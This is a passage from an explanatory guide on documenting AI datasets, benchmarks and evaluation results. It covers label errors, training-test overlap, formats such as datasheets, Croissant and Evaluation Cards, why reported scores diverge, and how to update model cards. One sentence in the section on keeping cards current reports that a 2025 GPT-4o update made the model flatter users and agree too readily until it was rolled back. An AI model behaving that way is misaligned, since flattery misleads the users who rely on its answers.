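corrected lead = published lead − difference in wrong labels reproduced + difference in right answers on mislabelled items

Correcting the wrong labels can change each model's score by at most the share of labels that are wrong, so it can change one model's lead over another by up to twice that share. If 3% of labels are wrong, only a lead of more than six points is certain to survive. Nearly half the tasks in the airline part of τ-bench are faulty, so correcting them could reverse any lead that a leaderboard is likely to show.

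This is the worst case. If the wrong labels are random slips, two models will probably disagree with them about equally often, and the ranking will usually survive. The risk is greater if one model was trained on data with the same mistakes, or if the models' scores are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers tests of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, argues that wrong labels start to decide the ranking once the leading systems are within a point of each other.

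A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong labels. With 1,000 items, each score has a margin of error of about two points either way. With 100,000 items, the margin falls to about 0.2 points, but if 3% of the labels are still wrong, correcting them could change one model's lead over another by six points.

Creators can estimate the error rate fairly cheaply by having experts relabel a random sample. If they find 15 wrong labels among 500 items, the estimated rate is 3%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. A list of the faulty items is more useful, because anyone with the models' answers can then exclude those items and recalculate the scores.

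### Checking the training data for overlap and fit

A model can score well on a test item because the item, or something very similar, was in its training data. About 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a near-duplicate in the training portion. Labeled Faces in the Wild keeps the people in its training portion out of its test portion, so a program can't succeed by memorizing their faces. Most RVL-CDIP documents also carry an identification code from a lawsuit, and a program that uses only those codes gets 69% right.

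When the training and test data come from different places, the reader can compare the two datasheets. The most useful answers to compare are the sources and the collection dates. If a developer finished collecting training data in January, a test written in March can't be in it, though the articles the test is based on might be.

The same answers help a reader judge whether a model suits their needs. Suppose a supplier offers the shop a ready-made classifier for urgent messages, trained on emails to a bank between 2019 and 2021. The classifier has probably learned to recognise reports of stolen cards, but it may never have seen a message about a missing parcel, so the shop would know to test it on messages about parcels first.

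Datasheet answers that cover a whole dataset can hide problems in one part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises the documentation of XTREMESPEECH, a dataset covering four countries and four languages. But in the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was low, with a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For two annotators who each use two labels equally often, a kappa of 0.13 means they agree on about 57% of items, compared with 50% by chance. If a dataset mixes languages or countries, its datasheet should answer the questions on labelling and errors separately for each.

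### What a datasheet does not prove

A dataset's creators write its datasheet, and they may be mistaken or leave things out. Gebru and colleagues don't intend it as proof of what the dataset contains. The error rate in RVL-CDIP came from an audit of the labels, which even a careful datasheet couldn't replace. A datasheet also doesn't prove that the labels measure the right thing, although it may give a reader enough detail to see when they don't.

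The questions are also written for a dataset that mostly stays the same. If it changes occasionally, the creators can issue a new datasheet with each version. Data that arrives continuously needs different questions. Gebru and colleagues suggest recording the number of items per second instead of the total. The shop, whose chat log grows every day, could record the messages per day, the date of the copy it used for training, and the mix of languages in that copy.

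Writing a datasheet takes time, and it can reveal trade secrets or expose the dataset's creators to lawsuits. Gebru and colleagues think the benefits clearly outweigh these drawbacks. That is probably true for the field as a whole, but the creators do the work and take the risks while other people get most of the benefits, which may explain why so many datasets have no datasheet.

### Data Cards: several levels of detail

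Later formats tried to make documentation easier to read, extend it to benchmarks, or let software use it. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, describe a format that they developed over two years while making 22 cards with 12 teams. The template covers 31 themes, and its main innovation is to ask about each theme at three levels. For sensitive attributes, the questions go roughly as follows:

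- Does the dataset contain any, and which?
- Did the creators collect each one on purpose, or could someone infer it from the rest?
- Why did they include it, and how might it affect the use of the data?

The first-level questions are easy to answer, and the answers let people search hundreds of cards but have limited value by themselves. The last-level questions are the hardest, because the creators have to explain decisions they may never have written down. Readers found those answers useful for judging risk.

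Pushkarna and colleagues also found that teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which spread its errors to the new card. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure of an answer, but readers wanted to know whether a fact was irrelevant, unknown or secret. The shop's developers could avoid this ambiguity by allowing only three ways to leave a question unanswered: "does not apply", "we don't know" and "we know but won't publish it".

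Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, turned datasheet questions into ratings from −1 to 1 and gave the average for each area a red, yellow or green label. The labels are quick to read, but the ratings mix good documentation with good practice. A creator who reports that nobody consented gets −1 for that question, so a low average could mean either poor documentation or candid documentation of poor practice.

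### BenchmarkCards: documents for tests

A datasheet describes the items in a test but has no questions about how to score the answers. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) adds fields for the metrics, their formulas, the meaning of high and low scores, and ways people might misuse the results. Its card for BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, states that higher accuracy is better but a higher bias score is worse. A leaderboard that listed the highest bias scores first would therefore rank models backwards. The card also notes that BBQ covers only certain kinds of bias and only American English.

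Sokol and colleagues showed sample cards to ten people who use benchmarks, most of them doctoral students. The users liked the format, but more than half asked for sample questions and answers and for comparisons with similar benchmarks. A single example can show a buyer faster than a description whether a test resembles the job.

The template has no field for the test's version or for known errors. Creators could list errors under "limitations", but FrontierMath's history suggests that the template should have separate fields for both.

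### Croissant: metadata that software can read

*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) defines a format for describing datasets in a file that programs can read. The format has four layers: general facts such as the name, licence and version; the files; the way the records are organised; and the meaning of the fields, such as which records are for testing. The sample file for an image dataset called PASS includes a checksum, a code calculated from the contents of a data file. The checksum would no longer match if a single label in that data file changed, so it identifies a version more reliably than a name does.

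An extension to Croissant covers topics from datasheets and Data Cards, such as bias and the labelling process. The Open Data Institute, which helped write version 1.1, says this version can also record how a dataset derives from others and what its licence permits. A program could use the derivation records to find every benchmark that inherited a faulty label.

The Open Data Institute counts over 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone, but the platform generates the metadata files automatically. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, warns in its hosting guidelines that platforms fill in only the core fields. Software can identify a file's format but can't infer from the file why somebody collected the data.

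For 2026 the conference therefore required authors to add the rest: limitations, biases, sensitive information, suitable uses, source datasets and the presence of synthetic data. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced the rule in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (2026). Leaving these fields out may be grounds for rejection, which gives researchers a much stronger reason to write documentation than an appeal to good practice does. The conference's validator can check that a file is complete, but human reviewers still have to judge whether the answers are good.

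### How many dataset cards are complete

Hugging Face calls the document that accompanies a dataset a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the platform in March 2023. About 58% had a card, but only 30.9% had one with any text. The datasets with text in their cards accounted for 95% of downloads.

The popular datasets also had more complete cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that completeness still rises with popularity. This may be because good cards attract users, or because popular datasets attract people willing to improve the cards.

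Sections that are filled in can still be very short. Even among the 100 most popular datasets, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) looked more closely at 321 cards and found that 10 of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of them. Only 18% of the cards documented who had produced the source material.

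Research papers do better. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) checked 602 papers about datasets against 30 Croissant fields and found that the average paper covered 19.2. A language model extracted the information, and people checked it for only 102 of the papers, where the average was 21.7. More than 90% of the 602 papers discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the data collection period, which a reader needs to rule out overlap with a test.

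Documentation is weakest at connecting models to their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the metadata. For the other models, even a perfect datasheet may be useless, because readers don't know which datasheet applies.

### Training data from the open web

Large language models learn from text that software has scraped from a huge number of web pages. The creators of such a dataset can't answer many of the questions in a datasheet. They don't know who wrote most of the pages, and they have no practical way to ask for consent. Gebru and colleagues accept that this is common with scraped data, and suggest describing the group when facts about individuals are unavailable. For example, nobody has demographic details of each employee in a well-known collection of emails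 from the energy company Enron, but figures exist for the workforce as a whole.

Developers can answer other questions by sampling. If people examine 1,000 random pages, they can estimate the share in Spanish or from online shops to within about three percentage points, whether the collection has a million pages or a trillion. Sampling works badly for rare material. If one page in a thousand contains private medical details, a sample of 1,000 pages has a 37% chance of including none.

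Developers also publish less than they know, usually naming only broad kinds of sources, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.1. They may want to protect their methods from competitors or avoid copyright lawsuits. A full list of pages would be too long for the shop's buyer to read, but a short summary could give the collection dates, the main sources and languages with their shares, the rules for removing pages, and the amount of text that other models generated. Some laws now require summaries that cover part of this.

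The most valuable addition would be a check for overlap between the training and test data, which a developer can run without revealing the data. Suppose a search finds 20% of a benchmark's items in the training data, and the model scores 95% on those items and 75% on the rest. The leaderboard would show 79%, but 75% is the better forecast for new questions, unless the overlapping items happened to be easier.

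If a developer won't publish such a check, outsiders can look for signs of memorisation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* suggests using corrected labels. A model that memorised the old answers should keep giving them, so its accuracy on those items should fall when the labels change. This works only where the benchmark contained mistakes, and it can't show what else was in the training data. For its own decision, the shop can more simply test the model on messages the shop received after the training data's cutoff date and has never put online.

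## Making reported scores comparable

Two documents can report very different scores for the same model on the same test. LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the testers used different harnesses, which are the programs that put a benchmark's questions to a model and grade its answers. A 15-point gap could put LLaMA well above a rival in one document and well below it in another.

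### Why the same test gives different scores

Any part of the evaluation setup can change a score, and the table gives some measured effects. Two rows come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, and one comes from Anthropic experiments that ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises. The prompt figure comes from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

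| Part of the setup | What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GLM-5.2 took maths tests with and without the answer format its developer recommends | 5–10% lower without it |
| Agent | Models took SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with different agents | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Connection to the model | MiniMax's model took τ-bench through MiniMax's own interface and through a standard one | 23 points |
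| Hardware limits | Agents took Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of computing resources | 6 points between the largest and smallest |

The τ-bench row matters most to the shop. MiniMax's model would have looked 23 points worse at customer service if a tester or a shop had connected it through the standard interface.

Testers also don't always run the whole test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified on two of its models because of technical difficulties. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could score anywhere from about 67% to 71% on all 500. New versions of a test also make scores hard to compare. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, dropped eight of the 74 tasks and revised 20, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. It also reset the limits on time, processors and memory. Dropping tasks that most models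 can do lowers scores, while repairing faulty tasks and allowing more time raises them, so nobody can convert an old score into a new one.

Prompts and sampling settings matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI compared how four popular code libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Each library used a different prompt, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, ranged from 0 to 1. When it varied these settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test is too small to rule out chance.

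The effect of an agent's setup can even reverse between models. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 cost less to run with Claude Code than with a rival agent. But Batzner and colleagues found that Claude Code raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. Giving every model the same agent makes a test consistent, but may still favour some models.

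Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies three attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and reports pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each task, a developer who counted the best of three independent attempts would report about 94% rather than 60%.

Scoring rules can differ even when the metric has the same name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

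perplexity = e^(total prediction loss ÷ number of units)

Some testers count tokens as the units and others count words. Batzner and colleagues give both results for two models on the same text:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

The total loss is the same across each row. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's per token but 72% of OPT's per word, because Llama splits the text into more tokens (about 1.28 per word, against 1.05 for OPT). A paper that reported one model's score per token and the other's per word could make the difference look much larger or smaller than it is.

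### A record to print beside each score

Government bodies have started to write guidance on reporting. CAISI took comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out principles for developers and outside testers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testers, excludes tests of agents from its document because they raise extra questions, such as how to design the agent. The shop's refund tool is an agent, so its developers would need to record more than that document covers.

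Ten lines are enough for most results. The table shows them filled in for CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Field | GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Score and uncertainty | 75.3%, with a standard error of 2.0 points |
| Tester and report date | CAISI, independent of Z.ai; 8 July 2026 |
| Model version and access | FP8 weights (a compressed version) from Hugging Face, on CAISI's own cloud servers |
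| Benchmark version and items | SWE-bench Verified, 489 problems |
| Prompt | The system prompt Z.ai recommends |
| Agent and tools | The ReAct agent built into Inspect, a testing program |
| Sampling settings | Z.ai's recommended temperature and output limit; maximum thinking |
| Budget | 500,000 weighted tokens, in which input counts for less than output |
| Attempts per problem | No figure |
| Scoring rule | Share of relevant test cases that the changed code passed |

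This record is better than most, but anyone who wants to repeat the test has to look up the recommended settings, which Z.ai could change. The record also omits the number of attempts. Judging by the standard error, CAISI probably ran each problem once, since one attempt at each of 489 problems would give √(0.753 × 0.247 ÷ 489), or about 2.0 points.

The scoring rule is less clear. In its report on another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) describes its scores as the percentage of tasks solved. Code that passes nine of a problem's ten test cases would earn no credit under that description, but most of the credit under the other report's. CAISI probably used the same rule both times, since DeepSeek's score is about 74% in both reports, but an exact statement of the rule would have removed the doubt.

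A developer that reports 50 benchmarks can print the shared settings once and list the exceptions beside each score, instead of printing a full table for each benchmark.

### Every Eval Ever: a shared format for results

Batzner and colleagues turned this kind of record into a machine-readable file format. Each file covers one evaluation run and has blocks for the source of the result, the model and how the tester accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional companion file holds the individual prompts and answers. One field records whether a lower score is better, which prevents confusion over metrics such as toxicity.

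Every Eval Ever launched in February 2026, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, and contributors can display their scores on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. Converters translate the output of three common harnesses. By May 2026, the public database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that repeating the runs could cost up to $370,000, excluding expensive ones such as agent tests.

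The format accepts incomplete records. A stricter rule would have excluded most existing results, since contributors can't supply settings that the original tester never published. When two records conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both so readers can compare their settings rather than trust a curator's choice.

Many of the fields are blank. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field is filled in each of the 31 source formats, then averaged across the formats. On average, temperature was present 23% of the time and the inference platform (the service or software that ran the model) 27%. But when every row of the database counts equally, the platform is missing from 98% of rows, because the formats that supply most of the rows leave it out.

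The shared format also makes it easier to find out why two results disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the answers one by one with the official ones. For one benchmark, the two runs used different examples because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. For another, the official answers from one family of models were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Neither fault would have been visible in an average. Even so, researchers can't always explain a difference from records in this format, particularly if nobody recorded how the original tester ran the model.

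### Evaluation Cards: tracing a score to its source

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that puts these results in context. They based its fields on a review of 52 papers and tested the design in interviews with people who run evaluations or use them to make policy. The site joins three sources:

- Every Eval Ever supplies the scores and settings.
- Auto-BenchmarkCards, software that uses a language model to fill in BenchmarkCards from papers and repositories, supplies descriptions of the tests.
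- Two public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as release dates and sizes.

The sources use different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The site's software looks up each name in a table of known aliases. If it finds no match, it tries again ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and then without a few known suffixes. A person reviews any names that still don't match.

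Each score then gets a path with up to five levels. The paper's example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced maths |
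| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the claim is based on one part of a 500-problem test that one company ran. It also keeps totals separate from their parts. For example, a HELM record for GPT-4o becomes five benchmark results and a mean score. The site leaves the mean out of its own averages so that no result is counted twice.

But the path has no level for the setup. In the paper's profile of GPT-5, Artificial Analysis's result on MATH-500 is 98.9%, not 99.4%. Reuel and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may arise because they average each reporter's results across setups before comparing reporters.

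The site adds four signals to the scores:

| Signal | How the site works it out |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if the temperature or the limit on output tokens is missing; agent tests also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run |
| Completeness | Calculates the share of 28 documentation fields that have an entry for the benchmark, with part marks for partly filled fields |
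| Provenance | Shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, whether anyone else reported one, and which risks relate to the benchmark |
| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that are too far apart |

The comparability signal uses this formula:

divergence = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The site flags any divergence above 0.05, whether the scores come from one reporter's different setups or from different reporters. For example, it flags GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 because they range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, a divergence of 0.142.

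The signals are simple enough to compute for thousands of models, but they are crude. A result can pass the reproducibility check even if none of its prompt is reported, and can fail because a service doesn't let users set the temperature. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, so Epoch AI's six-point spread on GPQA Diamond would trigger it even though the spread wasn't statistically significant. The threshold would also miss the difference between scores of 94% and 98%, where the lower score means three times as many errors.

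Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings, while the summary view includes a plain-language note that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. The shop's buyer would probably start with the summary.

### What the audit counted

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. Each of their main percentages has a different denominator.

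| Finding | Denominator |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one basic reproducibility field | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| The median completeness is 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| 98.2% have only one reporting party | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| 51.9% diverge beyond the 5% threshold | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

The reproducibility finding comes from gaps in several basic reporting fields. The output limit was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%, so both were missing in at least 89.5%. For agent tests, the evaluation plan and the limits were always missing.

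Developers' records were less complete than third parties'. Among 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, developers' records had an average of 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for third parties'. Some of the blanks may not be the tester's fault, because people often copy scores into the database from papers and launch pages and may leave out the settings. Either way, a reader who has only the database can't see those settings.

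The median completeness of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields, depends heavily on which benchmarks the software has processed, so it may understate how well creators document their benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the median falls among those without one, some of which may have thorough papers that the software hasn't processed. Of the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with a card averaged 93% and the rest averaged 11%. About 107 more cards of the same quality would give more than half the benchmarks a card and raise the median to around 90%, without any new documentation from benchmark creators.

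The figures on multiple reporters are the easiest to misread. Only 1.8% of the pairs, or about 900, had more than one reporting party. Reuel and colleagues found a divergence above the threshold in 7.2% of these, or about 65 pairs. The 51.9% comes from a smaller set of 181 groups, of which 94 diverged. Most of the 900 pairs were probably left out of that set because the parties had reported different metrics or different parts of a test. Reuel and colleagues could not check the 98.2% of pairs that have a single reporter, so the 51.9% does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

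Reported scores disagreed less often on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of the 166 models with scores from at least two organisations, only six had scores that diverged beyond the threshold. One was Llama 3.2, with 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, another testing organisation. Llama 3.2 comes in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example doesn't include the size, so the organisations may have tested different ones.

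The site is known to make mistakes of this kind. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names, the software had matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two different tests creates a false disagreement, while splitting one test into two hides that several organisations ran it, which would make the 98.2% figure too high.

The paper lists other limitations. The database contains only what people have contributed or software has collected, and it overrepresents English-language tests and leading models. The site covers only language models and has no structured field for overlap between training and test data. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts, and most were in North America. Reuel and colleagues also worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when the score measures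 only documentation and a badly designed benchmark can have all 28 fields filled in.

Developers can improve their records by submitting the missing settings. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*, results submitted through an organisation's own Hugging Face account get a verified checkmark. The checkmark confirms who submitted the result but doesn't mean the score is correct.

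### When developers choose different tests

Matching setups doesn't help if two developers have no test in common. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, written for the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) compared 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words. They found that developers often test different things. Some cards concentrate on benchmark scores, while others devote much more space to safety or behaviour. Even when two cards included the same benchmark, they sometimes differed in the reasoning effort, the selection of tasks or the agent used.

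Developers often write new tests because the old ones no longer measure what they care about. Many familiar tests have become too easy. For example, all five models in CAISI's comparison scored between 97.1% and 100% on OTIS AIME 2025, a set of 30 maths problems. But when only one developer runs a new test, a buyer learns nothing from it about the other models.

Campsie and colleagues turned the documents into trading cards, each with a few scores and a short description. The Free Systems card set covers 28 models from nine developers and lets readers compare them. The card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists the model's near-perfect score on a test of unfamiliar games beside a warning that the model left much of the work unfinished in tests of business processes. The cards make 28,000 words of documentation more approachable, but they have little room for test setups, so readers still have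 to check the original documents before they treat two numbers as comparable.

### Developers' results and third-party results

Developers have a reason to make their models look good. Epoch AI checked for exaggeration by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, released between 2023 and 2025, with its own runs. Seven of the scores came from the developers and one from a tester the developer endorsed. None differed significantly from Epoch AI's result, and the largest gap was 2.8 points. The comparison could have missed modest exaggeration, because a gap had to reach roughly four to six points to count as significant. It also covered only one model per developer and one simple test with few settings to adjust.

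Choosing favourable tests is probably a bigger problem than inflating scores. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI estimated about eight months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, but found that V4 Pro did worse on tests DeepSeek hadn't reported. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look weak. It isn't entirely neutral, though, since it belongs to one government and was judging a rival country's model.

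The test setup affects these scores too. SemiAnalysis lists 80.6% as DeepSeek's own score for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI got 74%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, agent and token budget. A buyer who compared DeepSeek's 80.6% with CAISI's 81% for GPT-5.5 would think the models were about equal, although GPT-5.5 led by seven points when CAISI ran both.

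Unlike most outsiders, developers can search the training data for test questions, study a model before release, and compare it with versions the public never gets. They also know which settings suit it best. Some outsiders get part of this access if the developer cooperates. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the developers' system-level safeguards, to find out the most the models could do. The versions the shop can buy may score lower.

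Third parties can run every model with the same settings, include tests that a developer would prefer to leave out, and check what customers receive. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some of the companies returned blank or shortened answers. One service never received the instruction about how much reasoning gpt-oss should do, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. A developer's card would not reveal these faults because it describes the model running as intended.

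The same faults can make a third party's score too low, and readers may blame the model. Testers can reduce this risk by first reproducing one of the developer's scores. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 with two tests, which also showed that the compressed weights hadn't noticeably harmed the model. If the scores match, the tester has probably connected the model properly, although a match on simple questions doesn't prove that the agent is suitable.

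The shop's buyer should therefore rank models only on results from one tester who used one setup, and use each developer's card for what outsiders can't measure. When the only scores come from different documents, the buyer can compare the recorded setups line by line. If the agent, the budget or the number of attempts differs or is missing, a gap of five or ten points is too small to decide between two models.

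## Keeping the documents current

Even a fully documented score goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Mitchell and colleagues' card for a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, shows how much difference a change can make. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude or disrespectful one that would probably drive people out of a discussion. The card compares the results for version 1 with those for version 5.

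Both versions were evaluated on the same test. Its creators wrote sentence templates and inserted identity terms into them, so "gay", "lesbian" and the other terms appeared in similar sentences. Real comments would have made a worse test, because attacks make up an unusually large share of the comments that mention some groups. A classifier could do well on such comments by treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

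The card uses a metric called pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pinned AUC measures this for one identity term at a time, after mixing the comments that contain the term with a sample of all the others. If the classifier gives harmless comments about lesbians high scores, they outrank toxic comments from the rest of the mix, and the pinned AUC for "lesbian" falls. The metric doesn't depend on a threshold, so it also suits customers who set their own.

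Version 1's low figures for "lesbian" and "gay" fit what some users had already noticed. If a forum's moderators still used version 1 but had read only version 5's more even results, they might delete harmless comments by gay users without suspecting that the classifier was at fault.

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release. They also thought that writing a card for each launch might help teams like Jigsaw's find such biases earlier, which is plausible because the test needs only templates and a list of words. But their own card skips versions 2 to 4, so it doesn't help anyone using those versions. The templates also cover a narrow range of sentences, so version 5 may have improved less on real comments than on the test sentences.

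### Which changes call for an update

Jigsaw's classifier had version numbers, but a product built on a large language model can start behaving differently while the model's name stays the same, so its card has to give more than the name. For a model behind an API (the interface through which other companies' software uses it), the card should give the full identifier, such as "gpt-4-0613", and the date of the test. For downloaded weights, it should give a checksum or the repository's identifier for that exact upload. The online shop's card for its refund tool should also give version numbers for the system prompt (the standing instructions the shop gives the model), the filters and the help articles.

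The shop can then decide in advance what to recheck after each kind of change.

| What changed | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every result, the known limits and the out-of-scope uses |
| System prompt | Requests completed correctly, wrong payments, and every rule the prompt contains |
| Safety filter | Harmless requests refused, harmful requests let through, and waiting time |
| Serving software or hardware | A sample of the accuracy tests, waiting time, and blank or cut-off replies |
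| Price | Cost per completed request, and whether another model is now the better choice |
| Data, such as the test requests or help articles | The data entries and every score that depends on them |
| Use | Intended use, the groups tested, the costly errors and the threshold |

A change to the system prompt can matter as much as a change to the weights. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, caused it to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model. ChatGPT's behaviour changed three times in less than a week, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout.

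Serving software is easier to overlook. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic hadn't changed the weights. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting. A card that described only the weights would have remained accurate, but it wouldn't have helped customers work out what had gone wrong.

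A card may also need an update when a developer offers the same model to customers in a new way. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and added details of the safeguards for API customers the next day, according to a note on the card's page recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks edits to online documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that works all day without supervision can do damage that a chatbot running on the same model can't.

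### Retesting, recording and retiring

After a change, the shop should rerun the tests the table calls for, with the same setup as before, and publish a dated note. This example note describes a switch to a new model version.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 October 2026 |
| Change | The refund tool now uses version B of the model instead of version A. The prompt and filters are the same. |
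| Reason | The supplier will withdraw version A on 1 December. |
| Test | 500 past refund requests, run once on each version |
| Result | 90% completed correctly with A and 87% with B. B failed on 20 requests that A completed, and completed 5 that A failed. |
| Not retested | Requests in Spanish; waiting time at the busiest hour |
| Action | Send orders with two delivery addresses to staff. |

Of all the entries, a hurried writer is most likely to leave out the one for what the shop did not retest. Without it, readers will assume that the old Spanish results still hold.

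The shop should also keep the old card at its old address, with a notice at the top giving the date the version was retired and a link to its replacement. A customer who disputes a refusal from August needs the card for the version that handled the request. If the shop deletes or overwrites the old card, nobody can check what the shop knew at the time.

Whoever approves releases is usually the best person to keep the card current, because they hear about a change before it happens and can delay it until the card is ready. A separate documentation team often finds out afterwards. The card should name a role instead of an individual, since people change jobs. When a company builds on somebody else's model, the supplier is responsible for the model's card and the company for its product's card, so the company also needs someone to read the supplier's notices. Some laws require developers to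 keep documentation up to date, which makes it riskier to leave the job unassigned.

The owner has a conflict of interest, because someone who wants to release version B by Friday has a reason to dismiss a fall from 90% to 87% as noise. A colleague should therefore run the retest, and the two of them should agree beforehand on how large a fall would stop the release.

### When a lower score is a real fall

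To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the shop can divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one sample of requests to another. With p₁ and p₂ for the two pass rates and n for the number of requests tested on each version:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time.

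| Requests per version | Standard error of the difference | z for a fall from 90% to 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 points | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | 3.0 |

If the versions were equally good, a test with 500 separate requests for each would still show a gap of three points or more by chance about one time in seven. With 2,000 requests for each, this would happen about three times in a thousand.

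A non-significant result doesn't prove that nothing changed. If version B really is three points worse, a test with 500 requests per version will produce a significant result only about a third of the time. The shop would need roughly 1,800 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A note of "no significant change" should therefore also give the test's size or the smallest drop it could reliably have detected.

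The more tests a model card reports, the more likely it is that one will differ between versions by chance. If a developer runs 13 independent tests on two equally good versions, there is about an even chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. A small drop in one of a dozen results is a reason to rerun that test before blaming the new version.

### Testing both versions on the same items

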